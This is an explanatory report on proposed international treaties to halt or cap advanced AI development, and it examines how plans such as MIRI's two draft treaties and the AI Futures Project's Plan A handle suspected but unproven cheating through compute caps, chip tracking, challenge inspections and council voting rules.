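# What AI halt and treaty plans do when compliance cannot be confirmed

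## The plans, and what counts as an unresolved doubt

Several groups of researchers and campaigners have published plans to halt or cap the development of advanced AI. Most of the plans aim to prevent superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, at least until someone knows how to build it safely. The groups fear that nobody could control such a system, and some expect that it would kill everyone. They also assume that no government will hold back for long while its rivals carry on, so most of the plans are for agreements between states, usually centred on the United States and China.

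An agreement like this needs verification, a way for each side to check that the other is complying. For AI, the checks will be incomplete because software can be copied in seconds, small clusters of chips fit in an ordinary building, and states do not open their military sites to rivals. Sooner or later a government will have an unresolved doubt, meaning it has some evidence that another is cheating but can neither prove it nor convincingly rule it out. The plans differ widely in what they prescribe in that case, and some prescribe very little.

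### What the treaties count, and how others check it

An AI model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, the share of that speed actually used, and the length of the training run. Treaty drafters cap compute as a stand-in for what a model can do, which nobody can reliably predict before training.

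One treaty draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt, sets a cap of 10^24 FLOP on training. MIRI's *Summary*, a short guide to the draft, puts the number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the cap, at about 30 as of 2025. GPT-4 was the first. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their top speed in a low-precision number format, would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A data centre with 100,000 of them would reach 10^24 in under three hours, which is why the drafters care so much about where the big clusters are. Crossing the cap is not the same as building ASI, and nobody knows how much compute ASI would take.

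Chips are also the part of AI that outsiders can most easily monitor. MIRI argues that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, while the hardware passes through a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and the machines for making them come only from ASML in the Netherlands. Frontier training takes thousands of chips, plus the power and cooling to run them. Computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Both detailed treaty drafts leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. That much hardware cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule exempts nearly every private owner.

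Counting chips becomes less informative as AI methods improve. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, matching a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would take only about 10^22 FLOP four years later, and their draft requires no report below 10^22. They therefore propose restricting AI research as well as training. They also warn that if existing AI systems could do much of the work of AI development, inspectors would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which is more invasive.

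Verification includes declarations of where the chips are, inspectors and cameras in data centres, measurements of power and network traffic, interviews with researchers, and protection for whistleblowers. Nearly all of that depends on the cooperation of the state under inspection. States can also check on others from outside, without their cooperation, using national technical means, which are their own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing. The treaty drafts borrow an old arms control rule under which parties promise not to interfere with each other's national technical means or deliberately hide things from them.

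Much of the equipment for monitoring chips from the inside does not yet exist in a form that rivals would trust. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, reported in August on the small group of engineers working on it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that monitoring technology for data centres could be ready in one to two years. An agreement signed before the technology is ready would rely on inspectors and intelligence services.

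### The plans

Two of the plans are full treaty texts of fifteen articles each, and they share much of their wording. The book draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared online with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires states to gather their AI chips into declared sites, and creates an International Superintelligence Agency to run the system.

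The report draft, by Scher and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team, dates from November 2025. It keeps the same cap but puts the United States and China in charge. A shorter version in the 2026 proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI leaves out the fifteen articles and refers readers to the full report for them. It so changes no clause on compliance, and the full report remains the text to cite.

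*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets out an older and much shorter treaty. It starts with a ban above 10^24 FLOP and regulation above 10^21, and it prohibits human-level AI and ASI outright, whatever compute they take. It enters into force after two ratifications. No central body runs it at first. The parties enforce it at home and promise to negotiate in good faith over an international agency.

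*A Narrow Path* (Miotti and others, 2024), published by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes to prevent superintelligence from being built for 20 years. It starts with national prohibitions and licensing, followed by an international system with its own commission.

Otto Barten's Existential Risk Observatory proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2024 and 2025. Under the treaty, government AI safety institutes would audit models above a compute threshold and could order a pause if the risk of losing control became unacceptable. "Conditional" here means that a pause depends on the level of danger. The term "conditional pause" has a different meaning, a halt that a party keeps only while it can verify that others are halting too.

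In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, sets a much higher limit of 10^27 FLOP for training and a second cap on how fast anyone may run a model. His plan relies heavily on security features built into chips. National law would come first, followed by agreement between the major powers.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its Plan A on July 9, 2026, in *AI 2040*, a scenario that contains no treaty articles. In the scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) write in the launch post, also titled *AI 2040*, that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. They stress that they are recommending this course, not predicting it. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* calls Plan A, at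 the most basic level, an arms control deal.

Under Plan A, AI development continues slowly and in public view. All AI research becomes open, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments would find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can visit. The two countries deliberately enter a balance called mutually assured compute destruction, which depends on each side's chips being vulnerable.

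In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies announced new commitments. Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assesses these commitments and the state of the technology. A few weeks before the announcement, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. The letter came from staff rather than the companies, and it requested the means to slow down together without promising to do so.

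*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on deterrence instead of a treaty. It predicts that rivals will sabotage any government's bid for dominance through AI, by cyberattack first and by force if necessary. Nobody has to prove a breach because there are no agreed rules, but a government still has to decide how sure it must be before it sabotages a rival's project.

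### Who runs the two MIRI drafts

The book draft and the report draft agree on most of what states must do. They disagree on who decides, and this matters more for unresolved doubt than any difference in their technical limits.

| | Book draft | Report draft |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, plus ten elected for two-year terms | The United States and China at first; others may join |
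| Decisions | Majority vote; two-thirds to appoint or recall the Director-General | Consensus; without it, no change |
| Assembly of all parties | Yes, with one vote each | None |
| Monitoring and inspection | The agency's own staff | The parties, with a Coalition Technical Body coordinating |
| Access to data on declared training runs | The agency; other parties only after it determines a violation | The technical body, the United States and China |

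No state has a veto on the book draft's council, so the other members could outvote the United States or China. A quorum is ten members, so as few as six votes could change the limit on training runs. It is hard to picture either country agreeing to that, and the report draft looks like a response to this problem. Scher and colleagues write that decision-making should reflect geopolitical realities, and they give the two leading AI powers all the authority.

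A two-member council that works by consensus can deadlock, because either member can block any active decision, including one about its own conduct. The draft has no rule that a member under suspicion must stand aside.

The two drafts also differ in how much information governments get. Under the book draft, a worried government has to trust the agency's judgment, because the agency keeps what it learns about declared training runs to itself unless it concludes that a run broke the treaty. The report draft gives the United States and China all the information the technical body holds, and each also runs its own verification effort. They would have much better grounds for a suspicion than any member of the book draft's assembly, but would find it harder to turn that suspicion into a ruling.

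### Four states of knowledge

Suppose one party's satellite photographs a new windowless hall in another party's territory, with cooling equipment and a power line that would suit ten thousand AI chips. The owner declares it a centre for weather modelling.

If inspectors count the machines in a building and find only ordinary processors, they have confirmed compliance for that building and that week. If the owner shows them only half the hall and cites military secrecy for the rest, the doubt is unresolved. An engineer who defects with the logs of a large training run provides credible evidence of cheating. There is a finding of violation only once the body named in the treaty formally decides that a party broke the rules.

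A case need not pass through these states in order, and two governments can place it in different states on the same day. An intelligence service may have an intercept that convinces its own leaders but that it cannot share without losing the source. That government would consider the evidence credible, while the council would still consider it a doubt, possibly one that looks self-serving.

The MIRI drafts attach their strongest measures to the last two states. A finding of violation can lead to penalties, and credible evidence can lead to Protective Actions, the drafts' term for sabotage, seizure or military strikes to stop prohibited AI development. Neither draft defines credible evidence, though both have long lists of definitions. Both presume that anyone whose AI development exceeds the training limits without authorization is trying to build ASI, so the accuser does not have to prove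 intent. This presumption does not help when nobody is sure whether the training took place, which is the more likely problem.

The drafts give a party several ways to reduce doubt: it can ask questions, request a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site) and take the matter to the council. If these steps are inconclusive, chips whose use nobody can adequately check must still be switched off. This rule works for hardware that inspectors have found, but not for hardware they only suspect exists. The treaty by Miotti offers less. Parties must report suspected development of highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council, investigate credible threats, and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The text does not specify what happens if an investigation is inconclusive.

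A plan can be quite precise about proven cheating and still leave a government without instructions for the situation it is most likely to face, which is suspected cheating that it can't confirm. Nuclear arms control has long experience with such doubts, and the first lesson that *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws from it for AI is that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. The halt plans make this advice hard to follow. A nuclear treaty between large arsenals can survive a few hidden warheads, since they barely change the balance. But the MIRI authors think that a single hidden ASI project, if it succeeded, would kill everyone. A government that believes them has reason to treat even a small probability of cheating as an emergency, but doing so every time will wreck the agreement over false alarms.

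### Four tests for a response to doubt

The plan has to say what happens when compliance is in doubt, before anyone has proved a violation, and who acts. "The parties shall consult" is a response of a kind, but it doesn't tell a government what to do next if it gets an evasive answer.

Others can use satellites, sanctions and sabotage without the suspect's consent. Inspections need consent because the suspect has to let the inspectors in, and a shutdown needs it unless the chips have a remote switch that the owner cannot disable. A response that needs consent works well on an innocent party with nothing to hide. A guilty party can stall, and its refusal adds to the ambiguous evidence, since innocent states also refuse to let foreigners into their military sites.

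Whether a response comes in time depends on breakout time, the period from the start of a violation to the point where others can no longer stop its result. Scher and colleagues concede that this period could be short under their plan. If the world scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their plan instead keeps the chips running under supervision so that people can go on using existing AI. A state that expelled the inspectors would therefore already have the hardware, and a procedure that takes months could be too slow to stop it.

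The last test is whether the response leaves the doubter a reason to keep complying. It is easy to overlook because it concerns the state that has done nothing wrong. A government that suspects a rival but has no effective way to act on the suspicion bears all the disadvantages of its own restraint and may get nothing in return. Scher and colleagues expect each of the two powers to assume that the other is hiding chips. They also describe how leaders could end up weighing the risk that a covert project builds ASI despite the agreement against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building it themselves. A halt can end this way even if no one cheats, as long as both sides keep doubting and neither has a better response than leaving.

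## How much doubt partial monitoring leaves, and how much time

Governments have argued before about how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that each number reflected a government's political judgment about how much uncertainty it would accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The talks failed, and the treaty the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests, which required intrusive inspection.

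The halt plans have to cover the hard case of a secret training run, because that is what they exist to stop. The remaining doubt depends on what inspectors and intelligence services can learn about undeclared sites, the use of declared chips, restricted research, and the running of existing models.

### Undeclared sites

The largest AI data centres are easy to spot because they occupy distinct buildings, draw a great deal of power and need unusual amounts of cooling equipment. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, the research group Epoch AI has catalogued frontier data centres from permits, company documents and satellite images. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the policy research group the Federation of American Scientists, is more modest about satellite images. It treats them as one more independent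 check on existing lists of data centres, which vary in completeness and accuracy.

Public information misses most of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 500 systems, compiled from public sources, that captures an estimated 10–20% of it. An intelligence service would find more, but a treaty would give some owners a reason to hide their systems from inspectors.

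*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that the search for hidden capacity becomes intractable as the size threshold falls to include smaller sites. Power measurements also become less useful at smaller sites, and signals intelligence probably does too. Even the number of large sites is quite uncertain. A 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim, which the survey cites, puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325, with 70% confidence. That estimate covers only buildings that somebody has labelled as data centres.

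For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings. States would locate each chip once, through declarations and inspections or at the factory, and then monitor it. This is plausible for new chips because the supply chain is narrow. If states can stop anyone from acquiring chips outside the system, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins.

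Chips that go missing before then remain a problem, and some have already gone missing. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes large-scale smuggling that undermines American export controls. One member of the team behind the report draft guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. Chips wear out, so this hidden stock should shrink if the factories are under control, but nobody has a good estimate of how fast.

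Plan A models a Chinese effort to divert chips that starts a year before the deal. It estimates how much of the world's AI computing power China could acquire without the United States getting unambiguous evidence, and its 80% range is 0.1% to 1.4%. In Plan A's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million of them. The United States might well have some ambiguous evidence of a diversion on that scale, which would leave it with exactly the kind of doubt that the treaties handle badly.

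The report draft already banned using chips spread across many small sites for a joint training run, but its rule on which clusters must register was too loose to make the ban easy to enforce. In April 2026, after a simulation study, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* announced a tighter definition of those clusters that counts memory as well as speed. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles a violator's costs and multiplies the number of sites needed by five. It now considers it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret, partly because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites and any technician might report it. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on people being willing to inform on their own government. The simulation also extrapolates from published experiments to larger scales that nobody has tried.

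### Declared chips

Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at declared sites immediately. It is much harder to establish what the chips are doing.

One method is compute accounting, in which the owner keeps a register of every job, inspectors check its accuracy, and the owner then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a prohibited training run. To check an entry, inspectors could re-run part of the job, but they would need a data centre that both governments trust not to leak the owner's secrets. Scher and Thiergart think this would be hard to arrange. They are more hopeful about limiting the flow of data in and out of small groups of chips. The chips could still answer users' questions, which takes little data, but they couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Another option is to put a tamper-proof processor beside each chip to compare the chip's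 memory with the declared job. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) draw on 18 expert interviews to propose combining six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence.

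A complete version of any layer could verify compliance by itself, and a violator would have to defeat all of them. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could be ready much sooner, but their effectiveness is unclear. A whistleblower programme depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people can lie.

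*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, judges that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would need special verification hardware and a jointly verified data centre. Until states can verify compliance, a treaty that paused training would probably mean shutting down data centres, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a December review by a blogger who claims no expertise.

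AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic. It argues that inspectors who worked alongside staff at laboratories and data centres, with access to digital records, hardware and employees, could make it extremely difficult to carry out an unapproved training run unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart agree that more access can often make up for missing technology. That seems right for declared sites where inspectors can go anywhere, but it doesn't help with sites they don't know about.

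Daley's main argument is that improvements in AI verification undermine each other. Inspectors who see more also learn more secrets, so the host restricts their access, and the restrictions leave doubt about compliance. Better tools for analysing the data make violations easier to catch, but they also make it easier to infer things the host never agreed to reveal. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then cite the remaining doubt to demand still more access.

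The most specific error figure comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for companies rather than rival states. Each AI company would log all its computing, sort it into capabilities research and other uses, and publish the split, perhaps every two weeks, after an outside auditor checked it. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat. Monitoring with that error would be good enough for a rule that cuts research computing from two-thirds of the total to a fifth, but useless for enforcing a cap of 10^24 FLOP. If a company had a million H100s, 6% would be 60,000 chips, which could reach the cap in about nine hours.

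### Research, and models that already exist

Restricted research is even harder to monitor, starting with the problem of defining it. The report draft would ban work that makes AI systems more capable or lets them do the same with less computing, but it acknowledges that it doesn't yet have a definition precise enough to enforce.

Chip monitoring would miss much of the research on AI methods. Early evidence suggests that about two-thirds of recent innovations came from experiments that used less computing power than the 16 H100s that both treaty drafts exempt. Inspectors would have to watch the researchers instead. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development, a number auditors could plausibly track. But if the necessary skills are more widespread, auditors might have to track many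 more people. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a government determined to cheat can train new researchers.

Inspectors could also check the code for large-scale training on monitored chips against a list of approved techniques. An unapproved technique would be evidence of prohibited research. This check would not detect a new idea tested on a small cluster until somebody tried to use it at scale.

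Scher and Thiergart say that inference, the running of existing models, is difficult to monitor because inspectors would have to know about every copy of a model. They suggest keeping the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, inside secure data centres and watching those centres closely. This can't work for a model whose weights are already public.

Even in a secure data centre, the same model on the same chips might be serving customers or helping to design its successor. Dean and Larsen would count a company's internal inference as capabilities research if it supports experiments, data generation or the training of better models, though they concede that this is hard to define precisely. To apply the distinction, an inspector would need to know what the work was for, which power readings can't show. The limits on data flow that stop a group of chips from joining a training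 run are also designed to leave most inference unaffected.

### What an alarm is worth

Nobody has measured how often a check on a hidden AI project would succeed, so the numbers in this example are illustrative. A government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is cheating. It has a method with a detection probability of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%: the method flags 80% of real violators and 10% of innocent parties. Then it gets an alarm. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

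P(cheating | alarm) = P(alarm | cheating) × P(cheating) ÷ P(alarm)

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is cheating, and monitoring raises an alarm for 80% of cheaters and 10% of innocent rivals. In a thousand such cases, 50 rivals would be cheating and 40 of them would trigger the alarm, but so would 95 of the 950 innocent ones. An alarm therefore raises the probability of cheating from 5% to 40/135, or about 30%, so the rival is still more likely to be innocent than guilty.

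Suppose the government then gets an inspection, and the inspectors find nothing. If such inspections miss 30% of real violations and never wrongly find one, 12 of the 40 violators would pass, along with all 95 innocent parties. The chance that the accused is a violator falls to 12 in 107, or about 11%. Even after the best possible result for the accused, that is still more than twice the starting figure.

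The alarm multiplied the odds of cheating by eight, so inspections would have to miss fewer than one violation in eight for a clean result to bring the probability of cheating below its starting point. A second clean inspection of the same quality would reduce that probability to just under 4%, but only if the two inspections fail for unrelated reasons. Returning to the same wrong building, for example, would provide no new evidence.

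The result also depends heavily on what the government believed beforehand. If its suspicion started at 1%, the same alarm would raise it to about 7%, and the same clean inspection would then lower it to about 2%. If it started at 20%, it would rise to 67% and then fall to 38%. Two allies with the same evidence but different initial suspicions could therefore disagree about whether to keep the agreement.

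*How to Catch a GPU* notes that combining independent methods raises the detection probability, but it also raises the probability of a false alarm. Three methods that each catch 40% of violators would together catch about 78%. If each has a false-alarm rate of 4%, at least one of them will flag an innocent party almost 12% of the time. A government that waited for two methods to agree before acting would have fewer false alarms but miss more violators.

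False alarms also add up across sites. If every large data centre in the 2023 estimate were complying, a method with a 10% false-alarm rate would still flag between 34 and 133 of them. Governments would repeat the check many times over a long pause.

Nuclear arms control has a better record than one might expect from this arithmetic. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds no known major failures in the strongest systems for nonproliferation, American-Russian arms treaties and test bans. These systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious violation and detected all of them, though a violation that nobody discovered wouldn't appear in the record. Weaker predecessors of these systems missed major violations. An AI agreement signed in the next year or two would probably resemble those predecessors, because most of its technical equipment would be new or missing.

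### How long a hidden cluster needs

In the report draft's definition of a monitored cluster, 16 H100s perform 15,840 trillion operations per second, or 990 trillion each. At half that speed (50% utilisation), a training run takes the following times.

| H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 4,000 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 6.4 years |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 234 days |
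| 500,000 | 1.1 hours | 47 days |

The chips run about twice as fast in a lower-precision number format, which halves all the times. With either format, the drafts' exemption for 16 chips looks safe for now, but 10,000 hidden chips, the low end of the guess in the report draft, could exceed the 10^24 limit over a long weekend. An inspection system is unlikely to catch such a run while it is happening, so it would have to find the chips beforehand or evidence of the run afterwards.

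Most verification research focuses on larger uses of computing power. Baker and colleagues study only the use of thousands of AI chips for multiple months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 5 × 10^24 operations, five times the drafts' cap. A system that reliably caught everything within that scope could therefore still miss a violation of the treaty.

A project that breaks the limit is still a long way from building superintelligence. The drafters set the limit low to leave room for error, and dozens of models already exceed it. Before the final training run, researchers also have to find the right methods and data, which takes many smaller experiments, some of which will fail.

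Astral Codex Ten reports that under Plan A, a project using all of the 1.5% of chips that the two governments failed to find would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. But with 200 million H100-equivalents in the world, the missing 1.5% would be 3 million, which could pass 10^24 FLOP in about eleven minutes.

Neither number is certain to be the breakout time. The eleven minutes describe a legal violation that may be harmless, and the decade depends on Plan A's assumption that computing power is a main driver of AI progress. If clever methods can replace more computing than Plan A's forecasters expect, a hidden project could break out much sooner. Disagreements about whether a halt can survive partial monitoring are often about how much computing these methods can replace, though they may appear to be about inspectors.

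A response can work only if the time needed to notice a violation and act on it is shorter than the breakout time. A government that takes a year to gather good evidence and six months to agree on a response can cope with a breakout time of two years, but not with one of twelve months. Any time the treaty allows for replies and inspections must also fit within the breakout time. If the violator had been at work for three years before the first alarm, most of that time may already have passed, and the doubting government cannot know how much is left.

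If a state openly breaches the agreement by expelling inspectors from a monitored data centre with 100,000 H100s, everyone knows at once that something is wrong, but the state could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in under eight months. Other governments wouldn't need to spend time establishing the facts, so their main difficulty would be acting quickly.

### Smaller clusters every year

All these figures get worse as AI methods improve. The report draft assumes that the computing power needed for a given task falls threefold each year. At that rate, about 3,300 chips could do in a year's time what 10,000 H100s can do today in 2.3 days, and in the same time. The number needed would fall to about 1,100 after two years, 120 after four, and 14 after six, which is within the drafts' exemption.

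The same progress lets a project finish sooner on the same hardware. A 10^27 run would occupy 10,000 H100s for more than six years today. If efficiency triples every year, the same chips could match the result in about 87 days three years from now. A violator might therefore do better to hide the chips and wait, and for most of that time there would be no illegal training run to detect.

A treaty body could respond by lowering the cap and the size of cluster that owners must declare. Monitoring would then have to reach smaller sites, where *How to Catch a GPU* warns that detection becomes intractable. It would also cover many more innocent owners and so produce more false alarms. Astral Codex Ten argues that once ordinary academic hardware can train a dangerous AI, rivals who don't trust each other can't make a deal, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered machines. Plan A therefore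 aims to get what it needs from the agreement within a decade or two.

The threefold rate comes from a period when companies were competing hard and thousands of researchers were free to work on the problem. A halt that banned such research should slow the improvement, though nobody knows by how much. If the yearly improvement fell from a factor of 3 to 1.5, the 10,000-chip cluster would take about sixteen years to shrink to 16 chips, instead of just under six. Much of the halt's useful life therefore depends on restricting research, the activity inspectors are least able to check. A government that suspects a rival country of secret research also can't be sure that its estimate of the breakout time is still current.

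## Requests for clarification and challenge inspections

A government that suspects a rival of cheating can start by asking about it. The two MIRI drafts set out nearly the same procedure for this in their tenth and eleventh articles, with deadlines in hours and days. The drafts differ on who must agree before inspectors can enter a suspected site, which determines whether the procedure is much use against the United States or China.

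### From the first question to the gate

In the earlier example, a satellite photographed a windowless hall that its owner declared a centre for weather modelling. Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the worried government sends a notice of its concern to the host government, with copies to the Director-General and the Executive Council. The host must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. It might send purchase records for the machines, or a list of the institutes that use them.

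The report draft has the same deadlines. Scher and colleagues adapted them from Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for a reply. They shortened this to five because digital developments spread quickly, and they warn that even five may be too long.

If the reply doesn't settle the matter, the worried government can take it to the Executive Council. The council shares any relevant information it has, and it can ask its technical staff to compile more, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. The government can also request a challenge inspection, but it needs credible information about dangerous AI activities, another term the drafts leave undefined.

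Once the council calls for an inspection, the host has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, to stop the host from driving the evidence away, other governments may watch the site, and foreign officials may search any person or vehicle that leaves it. Ten thousand H100s would fill 1,250 servers of eight chips each, so emptying the hall in a day would be conspicuous. But the officials have to be at the gate to search the lorries, and the drafts don't explain how they would get there before the host has admitted anyone. Declared data centres have to be easy for inspectors to reach, perhaps within 12 hours of an international airport, but a secret one could be anywhere.

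Monitoring at the gate also starts late. If the concerned government waited for an answer to its first notice, the host has known for at least five days which building is under suspicion, and it could have moved the servers before anyone had the right to search them.

A government that fears this would want to skip the questions and request an inspection at once, but it is unclear whether this is allowed. The article on inspections lets any party request one, while the article on disputes mentions inspections as a step to take if the concern remains unresolved. A similar ambiguity has divided the parties to the chemical weapons treaty. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a law student's case for using the procedure, Greengarden (2020) writes that China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must exhaust all consultations first. The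 European Union disagrees, and its position is stronger because the treaty asks states to try to clear up doubts among themselves "without prejudice" to their right to request an inspection. The MIRI drafts have no such phrase and should add one.

Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors. Under both drafts, the technical staff keep lists of acceptable inspectors, which should prevent disputes over every name. But neither draft sets a deadline for agreeing on a team, so a host could offer access within 24 hours and then object to every proposed inspector.

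No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. That is nearly three times the seven that the United States asked for in 1963, but there are far more data centres than there were suspicious earthquakes. If a method with a 10% false-alarm rate checked every large data centre in the 2023 estimate, and half of the centres were in one country, that country would have between 17 and 67 false alarms in a single round of checks. A violator could also build a few suspicious-looking halls full of ordinary computers so that its accusers waste inspections on them. The council can raise the limit, by majority in the book draft and by consensus in the report draft.

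### Who can stop an inspection

The book draft requires a majority of the 15-member council to approve an inspection, presumably eight votes. The accused country has at most one vote, so neither the United States nor China could block an inspection alone. An accused country could still protect itself, because some members will depend on it for trade or military support, and six members could prevent a decision by staying away, since the quorum is ten.

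In the report draft, an inspection requires consensus on the council, so China could veto a visit to a data hall in China, and the United States could veto a visit to one in Nevada. Either could also block an inspection to protect an ally. Adding members to the council would make this worse, because each new member would get a veto too.

Scher and colleagues chose this design because they think no agreement is viable without both countries, and that each will insist on verification based on its own analysis. In their view, separate national efforts would give each government the assurance it needs while preserving as much of its autonomy as possible, and a small council can change the rules quickly. They cite as precedents the INF and START treaties, which limited American and Soviet missiles and left verification to the two parties without a central agency.

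These are good reasons for putting the two powers in charge, but they don't explain why either power should be able to block a visit to its own territory. The precedents weigh against such a veto. START I gave each side the right to carry out inspections without the other's vote for each one, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the treaty's first few years.

The voting rule determines whether a host that refuses an inspection breaks the treaty, even though no council could force its way into an American or Chinese military base. Under the book draft, a host that keeps inspectors out after the council has voted is openly breaking the treaty. Under the report draft, the host votes no and the council never calls for the inspection, so the duty to grant access never arises and the host keeps its secret without breaking any rule.

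The worried government would have some leverage. At declared sites, training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so a government that lost a dispute over a suspected hidden site could hold up its rival's permitted training. This might persuade an innocent host that objects to inspections to allow one. It probably wouldn't persuade a host with a secret ASI project, which would care more about protecting that project than about training a few medium-sized models.

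### Whether intelligence can fill the gap

The report draft relies on the two countries' own intelligence services to make up for inspections they can't agree on. This should work fairly well for finding large sites. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025), a talk at an AI safety event, points out that one H100 draws about as much power as an average home. On that basis, the hall in the example would use as much electricity as 10,000 homes, and a competent intelligence service would probably notice it, as the service in the example already has. But the host admits that the hall is full of computers, and weather modelling also takes a lot of power, so the hall's electricity use doesn't show which kind of computer is inside. To learn that, the service would need an intercept, a well-placed agent or a visit.

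Smaller sites are harder to find. Scher worried that both governments would set some chips aside before monitoring began and use them for secret projects, and he suggested challenge inspections to check suspected undeclared data centres. According to the report draft's notes, a determined intelligence service would probably notice a large project, but states may be unable to see what rivals do inside military facilities. Inspections are supposed to cover what intelligence misses, but the consensus rule lets a host block them, so a secret project on a Chinese or American military base could escape both.

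The draft requires the technical body to share everything with both governments, unfiltered. If American intelligence gave the body a report on the hall, the body would have to pass it to China. The same would apply to a tip from a Chinese engineer. Another clause protects whistleblowers' identities, but a description of what someone saw can be enough to identify them. Each government would therefore have good reason to withhold its best evidence from the body.

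Independent intelligence is still valuable because it can help a government reach its own judgment. If an intelligence service has watched a rival closely for years and found nothing worrying, its leaders may accept being refused access to a few sites. But when the evidence is ambiguous, the two sides are likely to reach different conclusions, each based on material the other hasn't seen.

### The chemical weapons rule

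Both drafts took challenge inspections from the chemical weapons treaty, but they reversed its voting rule. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can demand an inspection anywhere on another's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council stops it within 12 hours. To stop it, three quarters of all council members must agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The usual majority for matters of substance is two-thirds, according to *Executive Council*, a guide from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty. The convention's drafters deliberately made it harder to block an inspection than to pass an ordinary decision.

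That council has 41 members, so 31 would have to vote against an inspection to prevent it. Absences and abstentions therefore help the accuser. In the MIRI drafts they help the accused, because an inspection goes ahead only if enough members approve it.

| | Book draft | Report draft | Chemical weapons treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer a question | 5 days | 5 days | 10 days |
| Vote | Majority needed to approve | Consensus needed to approve | Three quarters needed to stop |
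| Deadline for the vote | None clearly set | None | 12 hours |
| Can the accused vote? | Yes, if on the council | Yes, if on the council | No |
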